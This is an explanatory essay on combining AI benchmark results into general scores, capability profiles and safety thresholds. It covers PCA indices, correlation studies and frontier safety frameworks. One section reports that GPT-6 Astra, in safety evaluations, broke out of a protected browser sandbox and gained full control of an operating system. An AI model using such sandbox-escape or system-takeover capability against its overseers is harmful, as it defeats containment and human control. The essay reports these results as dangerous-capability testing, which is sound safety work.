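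PCA gives all the weight to the three related tests, which get half the weight in a plain mean. The result is therefore the average of those three tests, even if the assessor calls it "general ability". If all six tests have the same mean and spread across the group, the system's score on the original scale is 77.7, compared with 60.5 under a plain mean. It would still be 77.7 if the memory score were 0 or 100.

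Which ability dominates the first component depends on how many tests of each ability are in the collection. Suppose the assessor adds three new memory tests, so that there are four, all correlated at 0.9 with each other and uncorrelated with the other tests. The first component now gives each memory test a weight of 0.5 and the rest zero, because this weighted sum has a variance of 3.7, more than the 2.8 for coding and mathematics. If the system in the example also scores about 20 on the new tests, it goes from far above the pass mark to far below it, even though neither the system nor the original six tests have changed.

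The three related tests' dominance of the first component is unusually strong in this example because the other pairs of tests have zero correlation. If those pairs correlated at 0.3, the first component would give a weight of 0.51 to each of the three related tests and 0.27 to each of the others. The three would then have 65% of the total weight, still more than the 50% they get in a plain mean.

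Allowing for measurement error doesn't help. A one-factor model would fit the six-test example perfectly by making coding and mathematics reflect the common ability and treating all the variation in reading, planning and memory as error. This describes the correlations reasonably well, but nobody who cared about memory would accept it as a description of the system.

The Epoch index also depends on how many benchmarks test each ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They suggest using results for individual questions instead, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Epoch AI's PCA includes one benchmark that is split this way, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its first three tiers have a weight of 0.25 and its fourth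 tier has a weight of 0.19. Together they have more weight than GPQA-diamond, which has the largest single weight at 0.30. There is a reason for the split, since the fourth tier is harder and helps to distinguish the strongest models, but it gives mathematics more influence.

### Diverse benchmarks and a narrower claim

Defenders of a common score reply that assessors should choose the tests carefully. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks to be as diverse as possible, and would check whether each candidate covers skills that the others miss. They warn that a collection of only mathematics tests would not represent the full range of capabilities. Epoch AI also looks for diverse benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues note that users can give more weight to those they consider most relevant.

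This advice is sensible but harder to follow than it sounds. Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example has only one programming test among its four benchmarks, but three of the six in their full proposal (HumanEval, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench) involve writing software. If these three correlated more closely with each other than with the rest, they would get more than half the weight.

PCA also gives a new test less weight the more it differs from the existing ones, because it correlates less with them. In the six-test example, the memory test measures something that no other test covers, but its weight is zero. Balancing the set of tests does help. When the other correlations are 0.3, merging the two coding tests and mathematics into one score before running PCA leaves four tests with almost equal weights. When they are 0, merging leaves four uncorrelated tests with no basis for weighting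 one above another, and the assessor learns that there is no common ability to estimate. In both cases, the assessor has to decide which tests belong together before PCA can give a sensible result.

Another defence is to claim only that a score on a common scale can indicate a model's level of general ability, not how many separate abilities it has. This claim fits high-impact capabilities well if the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models is about their overall level. It fits the definition of a GPAI model less well, because "a wide range of distinct tasks" is about breadth. Two models can have the same common score even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at half the tests and poor at the rest.

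A threshold on general ability could also miss a model that is exceptional at one dangerous thing, such as breaking into computer systems, which matters if the law is meant to catch such models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. For example, a model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

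## Keeping the dimensions separate

A *capability profile* reports a separate score for each dimension. For the system in the six-test example, the profile is the original table, with scores of 80, 78, 75, 70, 40 and 20. An employer who needs code repaired can look at the second score, and one who needs an assistant that remembers last week's meeting can look at the last. Neither has to accept someone else's judgment of how much reading matters compared with planning.

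### What a profile can tell its users

The OECD helped write the standard guide to merging indicators, but it doesn't combine its own ratings of AI into one score. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in a trial version in 2025, use nine separate scales: language; social skills; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking, including awareness of one's own thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; the handling of objects; and intelligence in robots. Each scale has five levels, with a short description of what a system at that level can do accurately and consistently. The OECD placed the AI of the time between levels 2 and 3 across the scales, though those ratings are now dated. It wants governments to compare AI's levels with the abilities that an occupation requires, to see which tasks AI could take over or help with. A total would be little use for this, because a high level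 in language would raise it without helping a care home that needs a machine to lift patients.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for reporting 18 separate dimensions in ADeLe, and support it with predictions. Their rubrics rate questions and models on the same scales, so a user can compare the demands of a task with a model's levels before trying it. Suppose two models have the same average, but one has a level of 5 in logical reasoning and 2 in knowledge of natural science, while the other has 3.5 in both. Only the second would be likely to fail a puzzle that demands level 4.5 in logic and level 1 in science, and only the first would be likely to fail a question that demands level 3 in both. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions based on demand ratings were about as accurate as those from other methods, or better, and held up better on unfamiliar kinds of question. They also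 found a difference that an average would hide, which is that larger models mainly had higher levels of knowledge, whereas models trained to reason at length had higher levels in logic, abstraction and understanding other minds.

A profile doesn't need weights between its dimensions, but each dimension usually summarises several tests, which still have to be combined. The OECD, for example, uses one scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points out of ten for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. A single level for both would hide either the strength or the gap.

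### Ten faculties compared with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a profile that compares AI systems with people. The profile covers eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also covers two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require a system to use several of the others together.

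Assessors would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. Percentiles put all ten faculties on a common scale, which raw test scores lack. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to merge the tests within a faculty. Simple aggregation would do, but they think a statistical model that estimates ability from individual answers could be more robust.

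They give no total score but suggest how to read the whole profile. A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. These readings apply the same threshold to each faculty separately, so a strong faculty can't make up for a weak one.

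A system that scores exactly at the median in all ten faculties beats half the sample in each, but it may be a different half each time. If people's faculties were uncorrelated, the system would beat only one person in 1,024, or about 0.1%, in all ten at once. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the figure is one in 11, or 9%. The profile's ten bars look the same in both cases because they leave out the correlations, so they can't show how many people the system beats in every faculty.

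### Counting the bars by eye

Readers can still double count informally. Someone who sees four tall bars and two short ones in a bar chart of the six-test example may conclude that the system is good at most things, even though three of the tall bars come from the tests that correlate at 0.9. That reader has applied a counting rule with equal votes without writing it down, so nobody can challenge the pass mark or the choice of bars.

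The DeepMind profile can lead readers to make the same mistake. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the basic faculties overlap and build on one another, and the composite faculties draw on them by design. A system that reasons unusually well could therefore score high on both reasoning and problem solving. Counting those scores as two separate capabilities would overstate the system's breadth.

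We know of no experiment on how people read these charts, but researchers have repeatedly combined the scores in published profiles into new totals. Burden and colleagues turned ADeLe levels into a count of thresholds crossed. Reynolds reweighted the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Fourati combined the same scores using a stricter average. Other readers probably want a total too, as these specialists seem to.

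Publishers could help readers avoid double counting by grouping related bars under one heading, or by printing the correlations next to the chart, since readers can't work out the correlations from one system's profile. Grouping requires a judgement about which abilities belong together, so it makes the profile somewhat less neutral.

### When one threshold is enough

Safety decisions often need no total, because one dangerous capability may be reason enough to act. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which say in advance what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. The main areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research by itself. The industry body for these developers describes their common practice in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Assessors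 ask whether a model has any of the capabilities listed in the framework, and a yes leads to decisions about safeguards or further development. If $x_a$ is the model's result in risk area $a$ and $t_a$ is the threshold there, the rule is

$$V = \max_{a}\; \mathbf{1}[x_a \ge t_a]$$

so $V$ is 1 if the model crosses at least one threshold and 0 if it crosses none.

If the six tests in the example were risk areas with a threshold of 60, the score for writing code would be enough to trigger safeguards. The passing scores in code repair and mathematics and the memory score of 20 wouldn't change that result, so overlap between areas can't inflate it.

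But each added test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as each added gate raises the chance of a wrongful rejection. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold on each test through measurement error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three tests and 40% with ten. If the errors in the three tests are instead normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, the false alarms tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one falls from 14% to about 8%.

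A developer could require a second, independent test in the same area to confirm each alarm. That would reduce the chance of a false alarm across the three areas from 14% to less than 1%, but it would also miss dangerous models more often. If each test detects a real capability 90% of the time, the chance of missing a model with one dangerous capability would rise from 10% to 19%. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. This makes sense if an alarm only leads to more testing, but less sense if it leads directly to a ban.

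The rule also does nothing about a model that falls just short of the threshold in every area, even though its abilities might be dangerous in combination. A developer who worries about a particular combination has to define it as a separate threat and test for it.

### Combining tests within one area

Assessors still have several results to combine within a risk area. The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods, which developers may use in sequence or in parallel.

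The least demanding method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can usually clear it. The Forum recommends using tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous areas without testing them exhaustively. Correlation is useful here for the same reason as in a screening gate, and it carries the same risk that a model could look ordinary on general tests but have improved sharply in one dangerous specialty. The Forum suggests that subject experts look for such exceptions.

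If the comparison can't show that the model's risk is low, developers may use a *bottleneck assessment*. Experts first identify the obstacles that keep people from causing severe harm. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, one obstacle may be practical laboratory skill, so assessors test whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory procedures, and often compare the results with the performance of human experts. If the model clearly lacks a skill that the attack requires, the developer can conclude that the risk is low, however much the model knows about biology. If the model overcomes every obstacle the experts identified, the developer may add safeguards or run a *threat simulation*, in which, for example, novices try to carry out a safe version of the main steps with and without the model's help.

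Bottleneck assessments therefore use "all" within a threat scenario and "any" across scenarios. If $B_s$ is the set of bottlenecks in scenario $s$, the result for the area is

$$V_a = \max_{s}\; \min_{b\,\in B_s}\; \mathbf{1}[x_b \ge t_b]$$

An alarm can only become more likely when assessors add a scenario, and less likely when they add a bottleneck to one. Suppose a model can overcome four bottlenecks, and the test for each detects this 90% of the time. If the tests err independently, the model will pass all four only 66% of the time, so assessors will wrongly clear it in about a third of cases. Adding bottleneck tests therefore makes the assessment more lenient unless assessors lower the thresholds or repeat the tests that a model narrowly fails.

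Double counting can also create a false sense of security. Suppose a model still falls short on three bottlenecks, and its developer treats them as three separate layers of protection. If all three depend on the same weakness in planning, one improvement in planning could remove them together. The number of remaining bottlenecks is then a poor measure of the margin of safety, just as the number of tests passed can be a poor measure of breadth.

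The experts may also have chosen the wrong bottleneck. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. Because developers usually test models one at a time, they can also miss how different models' strengths complement each other. An attacker might use one model for ideas and another for practical details, even if both had passed a bottleneck assessment.

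### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI used a single-area trigger for GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

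On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on early evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated any model Critical. Acting on "cannot rule out" makes false alarms more likely, but a false alarm here would have meant some delay and extra security, whereas a missed capability could have led to serious attacks.

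The evidence came from benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built another benchmark from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this benchmark and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

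OpenAI's announcement gives no formula for combining these results. The company weighed them together and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Overlap does matter here, because the first condition requires success against "many" systems. The V8 benchmark and the browser test both concern browser software, so success in both is weaker evidence of range than success in two unrelated kinds of software. The operating-system test adds more evidence of range than another browser test would have. Keeping cybersecurity separate from biology avoided any trade-off between them, but OpenAI still had the smaller problem of combining overlapping results within cybersecurity.

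The rating had consequences regardless of Astra's level in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards even when the company uses such a model internally. These include encrypted copies, tighter access controls, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. OpenAI also restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for users outside the company.

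### A ban that joins breadth and danger with "or"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, also counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first is that the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

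The breadth test and the danger test probably overlap, since overthrowing a government would take many abilities. The overlap doesn't change the verdict, because meeting either condition is enough for a ban. Joining the tests with "or" also covers systems that an average would miss, such as a narrow system with a catastrophic skill. It would also ban a broad system with no known dangerous skill. Sanders's reason, in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), is that a system smarter than people could act outside human control.

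The breadth test needs its own combination rule, but the summary doesn't include one. It neither defines "broad range" nor lists the domains. The phrase "domains or tasks" adds to the ambiguity, because writing code and repairing code are two tasks but arguably one domain. The sponsors described the test differently when they introduced the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes their definition, which refers to a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

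"Most" is more precise than "a broad range", but it makes a system's legality depend on how the domains are listed. Suppose that 60 is the human level on each test in the six-test example. The system exceeds it on four of the six, so it would be illegal if each test counted as a domain. If a regulator instead treated the two coding tests and mathematics as one domain, the system would exceed the human level in two of four domains, which is not most, and it would be legal.

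The courts might seldom need to settle this, because the bill also bans much less capable systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposed to the bill, explains that the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. A system that exceeded people in most domains would very probably have shown one of these traits earlier.

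If meeting any one condition is enough, the easiest condition to meet sets the standard for the whole list. Reason points out that the sponsors credit today's models with both of those abilities in their press release, so the bill would ban AI that is already in use. The sponsors might answer that this is the purpose of a precursor test, which has to apply before superintelligence exists. A court could also read "automate" as requiring a system to run the whole research process, which would cover fewer models. But with six loosely worded conditions, each sufficient on its own, prosecutors could wrongly decide that a harmless system meets one of them, and the consequences would be much more serious than under a company's safety framework. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

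### Yes-or-no answers without a total

A legislature could set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability and attach a duty to each one. A company would have to protect a model against cyber misuse if it crossed the cybersecurity threshold, and against use in weapons work if it crossed the biology threshold. This can answer critics who object that a law needs a yes or no, which a profile of ten scores doesn't give. The company would get a clear answer for each capability, and regulators wouldn't have to decide how many points in biology equal a point in cybersecurity. Each duty would also fit the risk that triggered it, which is harder to arrange when one total score triggers every duty.

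This would suit the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk if lawmakers are worried about particular dangers. It would not settle whether a model is general-purpose, because no single capability can show that a model performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". A regulator applying that definition would still have to decide how many of the bars in a profile are distinct.

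## How far AI benchmarks overlap, and why

People who estimate a common ability and people who publish separate scores disagree first about how much benchmarks overlap. If scores on nearly all tests rise and fall together, separate scores are mostly redundant and a single number loses little information. Otherwise, a single number hides real differences. Researchers have measured these correlations on several large collections of benchmarks, and most found them to be high. The cause of the correlations is harder to establish, and it determines whether counting two scores means counting one ability twice.

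### The effective number of indicators

The *effective number of indicators* is the number of uncorrelated tests that would carry as much separate information as the correlated tests in use. The calculation starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of its principal components. It divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

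In the six-test example, one eigenvalue is 2.8, for the skill that the two coding tests and mathematics share. Three are 1, for reading, planning and memory, and two are 0.1, for the small differences among the three related tests. The eigenvalues add up to 6 and their squares add up to 10.86, so the effective number is 6²/10.86, or about 3.3.

If all $k$ tests correlate equally, at $r$, the formula becomes

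$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r^2}$$

As the number of tests grows, the equivalent number of uncorrelated tests approaches $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between tests. At a correlation of 0.7, six tests are equivalent to 1.7 uncorrelated ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about 2.

The effective number can differ from the number of abilities tested. In the six-test example, most people would count four abilities (the shared skill, reading, planning and memory), but the formula gives less than four because one component is much larger than the others. Dropping two of the three related tests would raise the result to exactly 4, although the assessor would then know less about the system. A version of the measure based on Shannon entropy gives 4.0 for the original six tests, so effective numbers are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

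### Overlap in published scores

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applies the first formula to a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which lists 4,576 models' scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). The effective number is 1.7. BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the effective number by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval, which has the weakest correlations with the other tests, changes it by 0.30.

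Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Most of the agreement between two benchmarks therefore remains when they cover different subjects. (A methods note on Epoch AI's page reverses the two figures, but that would contradict the page's summary, in which agreement across categories is nearly as high as agreement within them.)

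More varied benchmarks overlap less. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated an effective number of 7.1 from 49 leading models' results on 31 benchmarks, which ranged from coding and mathematics to writing and tasks with images. This is far more than 1.7, but less than a quarter of the number of benchmarks.

Tests of AI agents show similar overlap. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks, including software repair, financial research and computational biology. Each model used two harnesses (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files), one shared by all the models and one from the model's own developer. Across the 16 combinations of model and harness, the first principal component accounted for 67% of the variation. The second accounted for 10% and separated the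 shared harness from the developers' own.

The researchers then looked for benchmarks that added new information. They started with the one least correlated with the rest and repeatedly added the one whose highest correlation with those already chosen was lowest. This produced only 12 benchmarks, out of 54, whose correlations with one another were all below 0.7. Each of the other 42 correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of those 12.

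The other 42 benchmarks may still measure something the twelve do not, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in one test unexplained by the other. The twelve do not necessarily measure twelve separate abilities, since some may look independent only because their scores are unreliable. CodePDE has five tasks and SLDBench has eight, so luck can easily change how models rank on them.

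The same study gives another reason to doubt that all twelve supposedly independent benchmarks measure separate abilities. Shi and colleagues hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for guessing each benchmark's average. Three of the twelve (BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym) were among the eight easiest benchmarks to predict, probably because models score about the same on them. Similar scores are easy to guess, but they leave the ranking largely to luck. ResearchCodeBench, FinanceAgent and LAB-Bench, also among the twelve, are better candidates for separate abilities, because the typical errors in predicting them were between 17 and 22 points.

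### One factor or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they named after skills such as understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Their eight factors are compatible with an effective number of 1.7 because the two figures measure different things. The effective number gives little weight to small components. Maimon and colleagues wanted to describe most of the shared variation, so they kept components with an eigenvalue above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variance. Krakauer notes a standard objection that the eigenvalue rule keeps too many factors when there are few models.

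Maimon and colleagues' method also treats the factors as uncorrelated. If a general ability raised scores on every task, the analysis would have to spread it across several of the eight factors. The result shows that tasks cluster in useful ways, but it isn't evidence against a strong general factor. Maimon and colleagues don't claim eight is the only correct number.

The highest estimate of overlap comes from cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight benchmarks and reported that one component explained 95% of the variance. They concluded that most of the tasks largely measure the same broad dimension of performance.

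This figure probably reflects differences in task difficulty more than overlap. The researchers describe a table with a row for each task and a standardised column for each model. An analysis set up this way measures whether the same tasks are hard for different models, not whether the tasks rank the models in the same order. With standardised test procedures, all ten models scored above 85% on CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice questions, and below 10% on a task that involves extracting attack techniques. Gaps this large make any two models' columns correlate strongly, even if every task ranks the models differently.

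In one CTI-Bench task, models answer multiple-choice questions, and in another they match software flaws to their root causes. Across the ten models, the published scores on these two tasks, once standardised, correlate at only 0.45. If one component explained 95% of the differences between models, the average correlation would be close to 0.95.

### Shared content explains only part of the overlap

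The simplest explanation for a high correlation between two tests is that they require models to do much the same thing, and sometimes this is clearly right. Sha and Zhao examined a benchmark of function calling, in which a model uses other software by sending it correctly formatted requests. Three of the benchmark's 20 categories are simple requests in Python, Java and JavaScript. Scores on these three correlate at up to 0.84, and the full set of 20 categories reduces to seven groups.

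Other overlaps are harder to explain by shared content. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects across the sciences and humanities, yet scores in different subjects have an average correlation of 0.95. Sha and Zhao found that varying the topic also made little difference in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. When they drew 100 tasks that all used one code library, the effective number of tasks was about 18. When they drew 100 tasks spread over seven libraries, it was about 19.

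These two figures are much higher than 1.7 partly because they come from pass-or-fail results on single tasks, which are noisy, and noise raises the effective number. The effective number for the whole of BigCodeBench is 29, but only eight components were larger than in randomly shuffled data, and only the first reappeared clearly when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

Berriche and colleagues tested whether similarly worded tasks in their set of 23 cybersecurity tasks ranked models similarly. Such tasks tended to, but the correlation between similarity in wording and similarity in ranking was 0.52, so wording accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how closely the rankings agreed. The rankings are noisy because they cover only ten models, which may have weakened the correlation.

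A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to which other benchmarks it overlaps with. Maimon and colleagues found that GPQA and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests, belonged to different factors, while a mathematics test shared a factor with a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source. They suggest that the mathematics and summary tests both reward exactness. Two benchmarks in the cybersecurity study test how well models rate the severity of software flaws, but their rankings of the models agreed only weakly, at 0.29 on Kendall's tau, another measure that runs from −1 to 1. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to different marking rules.

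The way benchmarks are scored can create a correlation between them as well as hide one. Google's Gemma-4 scored 4% on CyberMetric and 9.5% on SecEval under the benchmarks' original procedures, mainly because it responded badly to the prompts. With corrected procedures, it scored 95% and 78%. When a model fails several tests because of the form of its answers, those tests look more alike, even if they require different knowledge.

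### Compute, release dates and shared training

Tests can also correlate because the same developers have more of everything. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that extra training compute raises the scores on both. If each correlates at 0.9 with compute, their standardised scores are

$$z_A = 0.9\,c + e_A, \qquad z_B = 0.9\,c + e_B$$

where $c$ is standardised compute and the errors $e_A$ and $e_B$ are unrelated to compute and to each other. The correlation between the tests is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A *partial correlation* estimates what would remain among models trained with equal compute:

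$$r_{AB\cdot c} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Ac}\,r_{Bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Ac}^2)(1-r_{Bc}^2)}} = \frac{0.81 - 0.81}{0.19} = 0$$

Six tests of this kind would have an effective number of 1.4, lower than the Hugging Face leaderboard's 1.7, even though they measure six separate skills. Six tests of a single skill would have an effective number of 2.7 if they were so imprecise that every pair correlated at 0.5. An assessor who relied on the formula would therefore conclude that the second set covers a wider range of skills than the first.

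Controlling for compute doesn't fully solve this problem. Compute might raise one general ability that then raises both scores. If compute closely determined that ability, the partial correlation between the scores would be near zero, just as it would if compute raised two separate skills. Only experiments that train one skill at a time could distinguish the two cases.

Krakauer used release dates to estimate the effect of general progress. For 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the share explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and the effective number rose from 1.2 to 1.6. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. This suggests that some of the overlap, but probably not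 most of it, arises because newer models are better at everything. The 77% may still be too high, because progress on a benchmark slows near a perfect score, and removing a straight line doesn't fully remove a curved trend.

Controlling for model size gives a similar result on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sha and Zhao controlled for parameter count in the 3,502 models where they could determine it, and all 15 correlations between the six benchmarks stayed positive, though the one between MATH and MuSR fell from about 0.5 to 0.32. In Kearns's structured model, by contrast, the dominant factor disappeared. The two results are compatible if the remaining correlations come from several narrower abilities, each related to some of the tests.

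Benchmark scores also correlate for reasons other than compute and time. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise for benchmarks they know. A company that prepares its model for one famous benchmark probably prepares it for the others too. Those scores would then rise together because of the company's effort, and might stop doing so if it changed its priorities.

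The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on how widely the tested models' release dates are spread. Epoch AI's results for METR's time horizons cover models released between 2019 and 2025. Almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so time horizons correlate strongly with other measures that cover a similar period. One long-text benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

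### Correlations that depend on which models are included

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Across the whole Hugging Face leaderboard, MATH and MuSR scores have a correlation of about 0.5. Sha and Zhao also examined 188 models with published scores on individual subtests, a group in which well-known models are overrepresented. In that group, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was −0.64, and six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.64, no sum of the two scores with positive weights can correlate at more than 0.42 with both of them.

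Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size and describe it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. But controlling for size among the 188 models barely changes the correlation, which becomes −0.63, and they accept that selection or styles of training must also play a part. Selection alone could produce an apparent trade-off. If models become well known by being excellent at either mathematics or reasoning about stories, few well-known models will be bad at both, and the two skills will be negatively correlated among them even if they aren't among models in general.

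Including only the best models has a similar effect. Wang calculated effective numbers for three sets of tests, first with all the models and then with only the half with the higher average scores. The last column below gives the value we would expect for that half if the underlying abilities did not differ between stronger and weaker models in any other way. It assumes normally distributed scores and equal correlations between all pairs of tests.

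| Tests | Models | Effective number, all models | Effective number, better half | Expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 6 tests | 458 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| The same with 6 older tests, 12 in all | 295 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench, 7 tests | 37 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Keeping only the better half of the models removes nearly two-thirds of the variance in the average score. It doesn't change how much each model's results vary around its own average, so the correlations fall. Wang's figures for the better half are close to those expected from selection alone, and two of the three are lower, so they don't show that strong models are more specialised than weak ones.

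Overlapping benchmarks still matter to a regulator who compares only leading models, because they provide more separate information about those models than the figures for all models suggest. A benchmark that seems redundant on a leaderboard of thousands could help to distinguish the top twenty.

### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that models have become less alike in what they are good at. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers first taking the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then beginning to specialise. Because the models in each group came out within about a year of one another, general progress should have affected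 these figures less than it affected the 90% for all 19 models.

Specialisation is a plausible explanation for the fall, but there are others. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores bunch together as they approach the maximum, which lowers correlations much as selecting the better half does. The fall could also be due to chance. It corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.9 to 0.7, and the correlation between a single pair of tests would often differ by that much between two groups of seven models through luck.

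The 64% figure for the four models released from September 2024 onwards is weaker still, and Krakauer acknowledges that its significance cannot be tested. In all seven analyses with enough data to test, the first component was significant but the second was not.

Krakauer also reports that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the new weights were almost the same as the old ones, although Krakauer calls the rotation the most consequential result.

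### What a small sample can show

Several of these studies use few models because running them is expensive. The table gives the approximate 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.7, assuming the models are a random sample and their scores are normally distributed.

| Number of models | 95% interval | Where a sample of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 | Minimum for any pair in Epoch AI's comparison |
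| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 | Models in Shi and colleagues' study |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 | Models in Berriche and colleagues' study |
| 60 | 0.54 to 0.81 | Models in Maimon and colleagues' study |
| 4,576 | 0.69 to 0.71 | Hugging Face leaderboard |

When only eight models have taken both tests, an observed correlation of 0.7 could come from unrelated tests or from tests that rank models almost identically. Running each model in two harnesses gives 16 results, but still only eight models. Searching a large collection for low correlations makes the problem worse, because the 54 agent benchmarks form 1,431 pairs and some will have low correlations by chance.

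Large samples can be less informative than they look, because many public models are modified copies of others. Sha and Zhao's full set of more than 8,400 model evaluations covers only about 700 model families. The interval of 0.69 to 0.71 is therefore too narrow for predicting how a new family will behave.

Overall patterns are more reliable than individual correlations. The eight models in the agent study are enough to show that a single component dominates, because dozens of benchmarks show the same pattern, but they are too few to determine whether LiveCodeBench is independent of CodePDE.

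### Why a new model may break the pattern

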